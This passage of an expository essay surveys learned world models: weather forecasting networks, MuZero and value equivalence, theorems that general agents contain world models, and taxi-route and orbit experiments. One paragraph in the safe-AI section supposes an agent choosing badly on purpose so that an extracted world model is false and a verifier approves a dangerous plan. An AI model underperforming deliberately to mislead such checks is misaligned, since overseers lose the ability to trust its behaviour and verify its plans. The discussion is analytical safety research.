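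A planner also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, and a record of past weather contains few examples of that. Climate projection has the same difficulty, since people's actions change greenhouse gases and land use. Beucler and colleagues say that a learned climate model must let its users vary each such influence independently and must be tested under conditions outside the record. A model can make good short-range weather forecasts without meeting either requirement.

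### Do learned models show the butterfly effect?

Selz and Craig first tested this with Pangu-Weather in 2023. They ran ensembles from 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America, once with realistic differences between the starting states and once with differences a thousand times smaller. With realistic differences, Pangu-Weather's forecasts spread apart at roughly the same rate as ICON's, after an initial dip. With the smaller differences, ICON's spread grew rapidly, but the energy of Pangu-Weather's spread grew only about threefold in three days and ended up around 100,000 times too small. Anyone using Pangu-Weather to estimate how far ahead weather is predictable would conclude that there is no limit.

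In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig repeated the test with six learned models, including GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves equations for large-scale flow and learns the rest. Some, such as Pangu-Weather and Aurora, again showed no fast growth. Others did, but for the wrong reason. Their early errors appeared as fairly even noise all over the globe, whereas ICON's appeared where it was raining. In NeuralGCM and FourCastNet, the fast growth came from rounding in the hardware, because it disappeared when the models ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. GraphCast's early growth was closest to ICON's, but it too was largely noise. After about two days, all the models' errors grew at similar rates.

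In September, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models designed to produce ensembles: GenCast, AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. It compared 50 five-day forecasts from each with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, all starting from the same June day. In all four models, errors moved from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should, but the paper concludes that the models struggle to reproduce the errors' rapid early growth at small scales.

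This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Chen and colleagues used each model's own spread rather than adding tiny differences. At a scale of 400 km, the spread in three of the models was already about as large as it could get at the first step, as it was in ECMWF's ensemble, so there was no room for fast growth. Only NeuralGCM's spread began much lower, and it did not reach the level of the others. Selz and Craig's experiment is a more direct test, but it also relies on a single starting date.

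### Predicting the past

Selz and Craig suspected the training data, since the models had little else in common. To test this idea, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network based on Pangu-Weather's design to forecast the weather a day ahead, then trained an identical network with the inputs and targets swapped, so that it predicted the previous day. They ran this second network step by step into the past, which they call "backcasting". Forecasts stayed above an ACC of 0.6 for 9.1 days and backcasts for 6.5 days.

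Backcasting, or computing earlier weather from later weather, shouldn't work, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, just as stirring spreads milk through coffee. To run the equations backwards, a computer has to reverse this smoothing, which magnifies every rounding error, the smallest-scale ones fastest. When physics-based programs try this, the errors grow out of control almost at once.

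Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose coarse-graining as the explanation. Daily maps of large-scale weather leave out most of the small, fast motions, where errors grow fastest and most of the irreversible mixing happens. A network trained on such maps learns the average effect of the small motions on the large ones without representing the small motions themselves. It therefore avoids their errors, which would make its forecasts good, remove the butterfly effect and allow it to run backwards.

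A test of this used the two-scale Lorenz 96 equations, a standard toy atmosphere in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones and every detail can be recorded. Twelve networks of the same design were trained on data of varying completeness. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at intervals ten times longer than the solver's own step, behaved like the learned weather models. They gave accurate forecasts and usable backcasts (forecasts run backward in time), and tiny errors grew no faster than larger ones. Networks trained on every variable at every step behaved like the real equations. Their backcasts diverged, tiny errors grew explosively, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

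More complete data can make forecasts worse because, in the full system, errors in the fast variables soon spread to the slow ones. In the network that was never given the fast variables, errors in the slow ones grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, which they ran without retraining. Its forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with only the 24-hour network and for 2.0 days with only the one-hour network. Tiny errors also grew much faster with the one-hour network, almost as they do in ICON.

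Compounding error could explain part of this drop. The 24-hour network takes about nine steps to forecast 9.3 days, while the one-hour network takes 48 steps to forecast two days. The one-hour network also produces more small-scale variation than is physically possible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat this as a warning sign and don't claim that the network's fast error growth is the real butterfly effect. The toy system gives better support for their explanation, because networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the solver's short step. Taking many steps therefore isn't enough to produce fast error growth.

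Their result also helps explain why learned forecasting works with so little data. One older method searched the records for a day that resembled today and predicted the weather that had followed it. A 1994 estimate put the length of record needed at about 10³⁰ years. Neural networks can learn from 40 years of records, partly because they don't have to match small-scale detail and partly because they can fit a smooth rule instead of looking for a near-identical day.

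How much detail a planner needs in a model depends on the question. A coarse learned model works very well for deciding whether to move a concert next week. It is unreliable for judging whether better instruments would extend forecasts to a month, or for predicting the effects of a small disturbance, because its training data lacks the processes that determine both.

### Starting states chosen with hindsight

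Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit itself. They asked whether there is any starting state from which GraphCast would forecast the weather correctly for a month. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can work out how a change in each input number would affect the later error. They took the ERA5 state x for a given day, ran the forecast, measured its total error L against what the weather had actually done, and adjusted the start slightly to reduce that error:

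x(new) = x − η ∂L/∂x

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. They repeated this hundreds of times for each starting state, first over two days of weather and then over longer and longer periods.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, using the 14 days of weather after each one. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starts, they extended the period to 32 days. These forecasts had an ACC above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and their correlation with the real weather remained statistically significant until day 33. However, an ACC of only about 0.32 is enough for statistical significance, so 27.5 days is the better measure of useful skill.

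Vonich and Hakim argue that this would be hard to explain if small-scale errors made large-scale weather unpredictable after two weeks. They suggest that storms may affect the largest scales only weakly. If so, the lack of a butterfly effect in learned models would be only a minor defect. They checked that blurring didn't cause the gain, and got similar results in 12 cases using a different reconstruction of past weather.

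The obvious objection is that the optimisation fitted the starting states to later weather, and a forecaster on 1 January doesn't have the weather of 20 January to fit. Chaos also makes the fitting easier. Two starting states had to reproduce 128 later ones, but errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so a change of one part in a million at the start can redirect its weather 20 days later. Laskar used the same sensitivity when he steered a simulated Mercury towards Venus with changes of 15 metres. A tiny adjustment that makes GraphCast match the later weather may be correcting a mistake in the starting state, or it may just be steering the model towards the known outcome.

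The test in a second model helps to separate these. If the adjusted starts were closer to the true state of the atmosphere, they should improve any good model's forecasts. Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from all 732 adjusted starts. Its improvement was greatest at four days, when its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, but that result didn't hold in the larger sample.

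The comparison puts the adjusted starts at a slight disadvantage, since Pangu-Weather can use only one of GraphCast's two starting states and lacks some of its variables. So the 21% suggests that some of the adjustment corrects real errors in ERA5. The average adjustment also makes physical sense, as it strengthens the rising and sinking of air in the tropics, which other evidence suggests ERA5 underestimates. But much of the improvement seems specific to GraphCast.

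The length of the forecasts is even weaker evidence. Significant skill ended at day 33, one day after the end of the weather used for fitting. The forecasts fitted to 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary ones until nearly day 30, but the fitting had brought them close to the real weather by day 14, and any forecast that is nearly right on day 14 will be fairly good for some time afterwards.

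Precision is also a problem. Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days in the main experiment because longer fits needed finer adjustments to the starting state than ordinary computer arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, could hold. They reached 32 days by switching to arithmetic with about 16. No thermometer measures the air to even seven digits, so no weather service could find such a starting state by measuring, even if it were exactly right.

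Vonich and Hakim's experiment shows that model error alone doesn't stop GraphCast from following a month of real large-scale weather, which many meteorologists would not have expected. That is a reason to treat the two-week limit as an open estimate, but it doesn't show that the limit is wrong. The limit concerns how far ahead someone can forecast from an imperfect starting state, and Vonich and Hakim picked their starting states after seeing the outcome. They say that finding such states in real time remains an open problem. Without hindsight about the particular day, a forecaster could apply only the average adjustment over all the cases, and adding it to the ordinary starting states reduced the error by 1 to 2%.

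## MuZero and planning with a partial model

A learned weather model leaves out most small-scale detail but still forecasts the whole globe, including places its user doesn't care about. A planner with a single goal could leave out much more. The standard example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which plans several moves ahead without predicting what the board or screen will look like.

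### How MuZero chooses a move

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human. Its programmers gave it the rules, so it could calculate exactly what position each move would lead to. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues describe a successor that has to learn a substitute for the rules from experience. MuZero has three neural networks:

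- The representation network h turns recent observations, such as the board or the last few screens, into a list of numbers, the internal state s.
- The dynamics network g takes an internal state and a possible action, and gives the immediate reward and the next internal state.
- The prediction network f takes an internal state and gives a policy, which is a probability for each possible next action, and a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come.

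To choose a move, MuZero encodes the present position once and then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one branch at a time. At each point in the tree, the search follows the action with the highest score:

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value the search has found so far after that action, p is the policy's probability for the action, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all actions at this point, and c is about 1.25. So the search starts with moves to which the policy gives high probability and shifts towards moves with high average values. When it reaches a new point, it uses g to get the next internal state and f to estimate that state's value, then updates the averages along the branch. After 800 passes in board games, or 50 in Atari video games, MuZero usually plays the action it has tried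 most often.

To train the networks, the programmers take a stretch of a game that MuZero has played, encode its first position, and feed in the next five actions MuZero took. At each step, they compare the predicted reward with the real one, and the predicted policy with how often the tree search tried each move. They compare the predicted value with the game's result or, in Atari, with the rewards that followed plus a value estimate from a later step. They then adjust all three networks together to reduce the total error, which doesn't include any error in predicting the next board or screen.

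MuZero uses a latent world model, a learned model that predicts a compressed internal description of the future instead of its pixels or particles. Unlike many latent models, MuZero's doesn't have to keep enough information to redraw the image, and its internal states need not correspond to real positions.

### Results and successors

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network. Its learned model also worked well in much longer searches than those used in training. When given ten seconds per move in Go instead of about a tenth of a second, MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules.

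On 57 Atari games, MuZero set new records for the time. In the table, 0% means playing at random and 100% means playing as well as a human tester. R2D2 and LASER learn without a model. MuZero Reanalyze is a version of MuZero that learns more from old games by searching them again with its latest networks.

| Program | Frames of experience | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
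| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

Searching for longer helped much less in Atari than in Go. The gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even when it chose moves from its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate in Atari, and that by the end of training the policy had learned most of what search could add.

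The original MuZero modeled each action as having only one possible result. A 2022 version added a separate state for the moment after the player acts but before a chance event such as a dice roll, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) lists other successors that learn Atari games from limited data or control a video compressor. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) keeps MuZero's kind of search but divides the internal state into slots for separate objects.

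### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains why such a model can be good enough. A planner uses its model only to estimate how much reward each action will bring, so two models that always give the same estimates are interchangeable.

To make this exact, let v be any function that gives each state a number, such as a guess at the reward still to come. For a given policy, a planner can improve the guess by looking one step ahead:

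(Tv)(s) = average of [r + γ v(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The average is over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and functions if they give the same Tv for every policy and function in the set.

Imagine a warehouse robot on a floor of 100 squares, in ten rows and ten columns. It can move one square north, south, east or west, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. It earns a reward of 1 on reaching a charging strip that covers the whole easternmost column, and γ is 0.9. Since only the column matters, a model can merge the ten squares of each column into a single state. For a robot three columns from the strip that heads straight there after its next move, this ten-state model gives:

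| Next move | Columns still to go | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| East | 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| North or south | 3 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 |
| West | 4 | 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 |

A full model of all 100 squares gives the same numbers. The merged model ranks the four moves correctly from every square, although it doesn't record which row the robot is in.

Leaving things out also helps a small model get the important things right. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. On simple tasks, such as finding a way through four rooms or balancing a pole, the value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when both kinds of model had to be very small.

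In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues relax the requirement, asking only that a model give the right long-run value for each policy. They prove that if it does this for every policy that doesn't act at random, the best plan in the model is also best in the real environment. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper limit on the model's error in these values.

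In their survey, Chu and colleagues likewise judge world models by the quality of the decisions the models support. But a model that supports one decision well may be useless for a different one.

### What happens when the goal changes

Suppose the warehouse's owner moves the charging strip to the north wall. The merged model has no rows, so it treats north and south as the same move and can't guide the robot to the charger.

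A more detailed model could do worse. It might represent all 100 squares and get every column right, but swap north and south. For the old goal, it would be value equivalent to the real environment, so watching the robot drive to the east wall would never expose the mistake. With the new goal, the robot would drive to the south wall and stay there. Grimm and colleagues count it as an advantage that a model may assign any behaviour to irrelevant features. It is an advantage for a fixed goal, but a danger if the goal changes and nobody retrains the model.

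MuZero has a related weakness even when its goal stays the same. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 copies of MuZero trained on each of two simple control tasks and 20 trained on the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards that each copy's learned model predicted for various policies with the rewards those policies actually earned. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies reliably, and their predictions got worse the more a policy differed from the ones MuZero had followed in training.

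Like any planner that searches through many rollouts, MuZero may pick one that its model overrates. Jinke He and colleagues found that the policy term p in the search formula reduces this problem by steering the search towards familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. But the term also limits how far planning can improve on what MuZero already does. They speculate that the model may mainly help the networks represent values and policies, rather than let MuZero discover new strategies by looking ahead.

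### Agents that can reach many goals

A robot that must drive to whichever square its user names needs a model that includes rows as well as columns. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally in their first paper that as one adds policies and functions to the set, fewer models remain value equivalent, until only the true model is left.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent has a model. Their theorem in *General agents contain world models* concerns an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, doesn't act at random, and takes goals as instructions. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a door, pushing it and having it open, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth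 n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The failure rate δ measures what researchers call regret.

An outsider can then recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the robot pushes it, and the outsider doesn't know this figure. The outsider sets a goal that the robot can achieve in either of two ways:

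- turn left first, and then have the door open at most 6 times in 10 pushes
- turn right first, and then have it open at least 7 times in 10

The second option, at least 7 openings, has a 65% chance of success, so a good agent turns right. If the outsider raises the threshold by one, the choice is between at most 7 openings and at least 8. The first option is now better, with a 62% chance, so the agent turns left. From this switch, the outsider can infer that the door opens about 7 times in 10. The outsider needs to see only the agent's first move each time, and can repeat the procedure for every state and action.

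If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, which allow 50 pushes, the error is at most 0.07. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves this bound. An agent with δ = 0.9 would need goals about nine times as deep for the same bound. So if an agent's failure rate gets no worse on very long goals, it must have learned an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

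The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand times, the same agent with δ = 0.1 and the same depth could be wrong by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent whose goals concern only the next state, even if the agent is optimal.

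The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### What the theorem implies for general agents

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Training an agent that can handle a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If some part of the world is too complex or unpredictable to model, nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks there. The agent would have to keep learning as it went, at the speed the world responds.

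The theorem is less restrictive than it may sound. Its "world" consists of whatever states the goals refer to, which could be as coarse as "door open" and "door shut". The theorem also guarantees only a small one-step error, so an agent that meets its conditions may still be unable to forecast far ahead.

The theorem also does not settle how to build such an agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as establishing that general agents need world models, and presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of software environment for agents to practise in. One could also read the result as a reason not to build a world model, since a sufficiently general agent will acquire one anyway, implicit in its policy. Richens and colleagues lean towards building an explicit model, because it is easier to inspect and to plan with.

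### Replies and extensions

The condition on δ is hard to meet for deep goals because small errors compound. If an agent is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to succeed at each sub-goal, its chance of completing 500 sub-goals is only 0.7% of the best agent's. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves a general result for any suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from only the current state and goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent fails more often than that.

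Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For the door, with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, their limit on the error is about 0.03, roughly half the earlier figure. Most of that 0.03 remains no matter how deep the goals are. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check whether an agent knows a probability but can't be used to find one that nobody knows.

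*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* weakens other assumptions. It shows that simpler choices are enough to estimate a probability, such as a choice between several successes in a row and a single failure. An optimal agent would rather try for three openings of the door in a row (a 34% chance) than for one failure (30%), but it would prefer the failure to four openings in a row (24%). These two preferences place the probability that the door opens between 0.68 and 0.72.

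The same paper's extension to agents that see only part of the world uses goals that refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. The best strategy in the paper is to make one informed choice at the start and then move at random for as long as it takes. The result may no longer hold if the agent has a deadline, and an agent that sees nothing doesn't need to know anything about the world if its goals refer only to what it can observe. The extension is therefore weak evidence about real agents, which have deadlines and get instructions about things they can see.

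*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) deals with agents that aren't told which environment they are in. They have to work it out from experience, so what they know about the world must be in their memory.

Most useful agents fall between MuZero, which learns one game at a time, and an agent that can reach any goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that a policy that is optimal for a single reward contains only partial information about its environment, and calculates how much. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues prove that agents able to carry out a range of instructions must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to what a user might want. In their tests on tabletop robot tasks, planning with partial models earned more reward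 than planning with full ones because there were fewer actions to search.

### Proving that a plan is safe

A model good enough for choosing actions may still be inadequate for ruling out disasters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. This requires a world model, a specification of what must not happen, and a verifier. The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

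The world model must cover every possible future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also include outcomes that might not be possible, as a precaution. It doesn't have to be a complete model of the world, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and where people will use the system.

The warehouse robot shows how demanding this is. Suppose the charging strip is back on the east wall, and the robot must never enter the north-east corner square, where people work. The model with north and south reversed is still good enough for planning routes to the strip, but a verifier that relied on it could approve a route into that corner. The merged model doesn't show which row the robot is in, so a verifier using it would have to treat the whole last column as off limits. It would never approve a dangerous route,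 but it would also never let the robot charge. Guaranteeing safety while keeping the robot useful requires a model that represents the rows correctly.

A more basic objection is that any such proof is about the model, not the world. Frigg and colleagues used a fish pond example to show that a tiny error in the laws can ruin a forecast within eight steps. Adding a margin for error helps only if the modeller knows roughly how large the error could be. Modellers can reasonably estimate this for a robot's braking distance, but it is much harder for the effects of releasing a new organism, when biologists don't know what 91 genes do in the simplest cell they have.

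Proponents can reply that the guarantee only needs to cover a particular system in a particular setting, such as one robot in one warehouse. This narrower proposal is more believable but less ambitious. Many of the harms people fear from very capable AI would come from systems that talk to millions of people or write software for them, and nobody has a model that covers all the relevant consequences of those activities.

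Richens and colleagues worry that AI agents may become capable faster than people can build accurate models of the environments the agents work in. They suggest that their theorem offers a solution, because people could extract a world model from the agent itself and use that model to check the agent's plans.

That would help with ordinary events but much less with accidents. By the error formula, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within one in a million would require an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals more than two million sub-goals deep. The method also assumes that the agent does its best at every goal. If the agent chose badly on purpose, the method would produce a false model, and a verifier using that model might approve a dangerous plan.

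The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop Dalrymple's approach. ARIA also funded the February 2026 extension of Richens and colleagues' theorem to agents with partial information. The extension still assumes a finite world whose probabilities never change, so it is far from a verified model of a working warehouse.

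## Good predictions from wrong models in taxi routes and planetary orbits

MuZero's model leaves things out by design. A learned model can also be badly wrong by accident, and people may not notice because almost all of its predictions are correct. Experiments on taxi rides, board games and planetary orbits show how wrong a model can be even when its predictions are accurate.

### Learning Manhattan from directions

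Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied taxi rides in Manhattan because the correct world model is known to be the street map, which in their version has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each ride as a starting intersection, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east". Then, without showing them a map, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn.

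They used three sets of rides. The first had the shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points (2.9 million rides). The second had the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic (31 million). The third had random walks through the city (91 million).

All three models did extremely well on the usual tests. Each model's most likely turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. For new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99% of the models' routes were drivable, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

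The team then tried to draw a street map that fit 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route was otherwise impossible. The resulting map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other roads. For comparison, they randomly mislabelled turns in correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random mistakes.

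They also forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, and the model had to continue from there.

| Training rides | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

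The shortest-path rides averaged just under 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such rides would include at least one detour, which is close to the share of routes that failed. A single detour was therefore probably enough to make this model fail on most rides.

### Two routes to the same corner

Checking the next turn missed all this because a program can pass such a test almost every time without tracking the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random and ignores the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

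A better test comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states. It implies that if two states are really different, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move may not reveal the difference.

Suppose a map has four junctions, A, B, C and D, at the corners of a block. All the streets are one-way, and one road leaves D heading east and loops back to A.

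| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A (north-west) | east to B, south to C |
| B (north-east) | south to D |
| C (south-west) | east to D |
| D (south-east) | east, round to A |

The routes "east, south" and "south, east" from A both end at D, so the same continuations must be legal after both. If a model allows a continuation after the first route but not after the second, it is treating D as two different corners.

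C and D show the opposite problem. The only legal turn from either is east, so a next-turn test can't distinguish them. But "east, south" is legal from D, where it leads through A to C, and illegal from C, because east leads to D and the only legal turn there is east. A model that allows "east, south" from both corners fails to distinguish them.

Vafa and colleagues built a measure for each kind of mistake. For compression, they pick two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination, and have the model generate 30 continuations of the first. The model passes if it assigns every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% when they follow the second route instead. The compression score is the share of these tests the model passes.

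For distinction, they pick routes to two different states and look at the shortest sequences that separate them, meaning those that become illegal from the second state only at the last turn. There are two scores:

- Recall is the share of the truly separating sequences that the model also allows after the first route and rejects after the second.
- Precision is the share of the sequences separating the two routes in the model that also separate them on the real map.

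A perfect model scores 1 on all three measures. The team also applied them to two existing transformers that predict moves in the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
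| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The length of the continuations affects whether a model passes the compression test. The random-walk taxi model passed every time when the continuations were one turn long, but only half the time at full length.

The two Othello models had scored about equally on earlier tests, but replacing some of their moves confirmed the difference between them. When the team replaced 10% of the championship model's moves with random legal ones, the model completed a legal game only 5% of the time. The synthetic model did so at least 96% of the time at every replacement rate tested.

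This is probably because strong players and efficient drivers rarely make strange moves, so their records rarely show what is legal after one. The variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount, at least for the taxis. The traffic set had ten times as many rides as the plain shortest-path set, yet the model trained on it did no better at compression or detours. A planner's world model trained on records of competent people would therefore have the same gap as one trained on past weather, because its data would include few unusual actions.

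### Does the taxi model contain a map after all?

Part of the random-walk model's failure came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the same rides for six passes instead of one. Their model's compression score was 0.65, and 85% of its routes stayed valid when random detours replaced three-quarters of the turns.

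They then added a second training task, in which the network predicts its own next internal state from its present state and the next turn. This encourages it to store everything relevant about the ride so far in one state, much as a position on a map does. Compression rose to 0.71 and validity under detours to 95%. Training a network to predict several turns at once helped equally with detours but left compression at 0.64. However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this method improved compression, so the evidence is mixed.

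Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas made a more direct challenge in September 2026. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they examined the original random-walk model's internal activity instead of reconstructing a map from its routes. They found a distinct pattern of activity for nearly every intersection. From these patterns, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and work out where a legal turn would lead 89% of the time.

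They also showed that the model uses these patterns. When they replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position in the model's internal activity with the pattern for another intersection near the destination, the model's next turn was correct for the new position in 93% of trials. Using patterns for random intersections produced that turn in only 8% of trials.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the strange map implied by the routes to errors in how the model tracks its position. The model's patterns for thousands of intersections share a small space and overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in the training data, the signal for the current position weakens, and the pattern for a different intersection can take over. The model then picks a turn that would be legal at that other intersection.

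Losing track of position doesn't explain all of the model's errors, however. When the team kept reinforcing the correct position during a ride, the share of ordinary test rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. But the success rate under the harshest detours rose only from 63% to 72%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69.

The defence also applies only to the models trained on random walks. In the shortest-path model, the team could reliably identify only 13% of intersections and predict where a turn leads 24% of the time. The model's routes were almost always drivable and usually the shortest possible, so the original conclusion still holds for the model that appeared to perform best.

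### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in systems it was not trained on. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the last position.

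Next they fine-tuned it, which means they trained it a little further on a new task. The task was to give the force on a planet, which Newton's law makes a simple function of the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

The predicted forces were poor. To see what law they implied, the team used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including

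F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

None of the laws the search found was Newton's. But when the team gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

The formulas probably mean little. If m₁ is the planet's mass in units of the Sun's, it is at most a thousandth, so the formula above gives almost the same force for every planet. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow no law. The results show that the predicted forces don't obey Newton's law, but not that the transformer contains another law based on cosines.

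The comparison with the nearest-neighbour method is also less fair than it looks. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, just as heavy and light stones fall alike, so the transformer couldn't have learned the masses of most planets from their orbits. The team partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. A model that had learned how force varies with distance could have used those two to work out the others. The team also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, and the recovered law was still wrong.

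### The inductive bias probe

Predicting forces is only one possible task, so Vafa and colleagues devised a broader test. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some over others. If a network has learned a world model, its guesses on new tasks should depend on the true state of the world.

Take the map with four junctions again, and give each junction a random label, 0 or 1. Fine-tune the model on a few labelled routes, among them "east, south" with the label 1, then ask it to label "south, east". Both routes end at D, so a model organised by junctions should answer 1 again. For a junction that appears in none of the labelled routes, there is no right answer. The probe therefore doesn't measure accuracy. It repeats the exercise with many random labellings and records two things:

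- respecting state: how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer
- distinguishing state: how often two inputs in different states get different answers

An ordinary prediction test measures how well a model performs its original task. The compression and distinction measures test performance on that task more closely. The inductive bias probe instead tests what the model carries over to a new task.

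For planets, where states are continuous, the team used 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of a planet's state, and checked whether planets in similar states got similar answers. Often they didn't, and planets in very different states often got similar answers.

In Othello, a transformer whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones, where 1 is perfect. An untrained network scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, even if their discs differed. Models fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got discs wrong in ways that didn't change the legal moves.

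Despite these scores, the transformer's original training helped with a new task. When the team fine-tuned it to predict which player had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, against 75% for a network without that training. Vafa and colleagues found that models with better probe scores generally did better on such tasks, but they compared only five types of network. A low score is better evidence that a model will generalise badly from a few examples than that it has no information about the board.

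### Recovering Newton's forces

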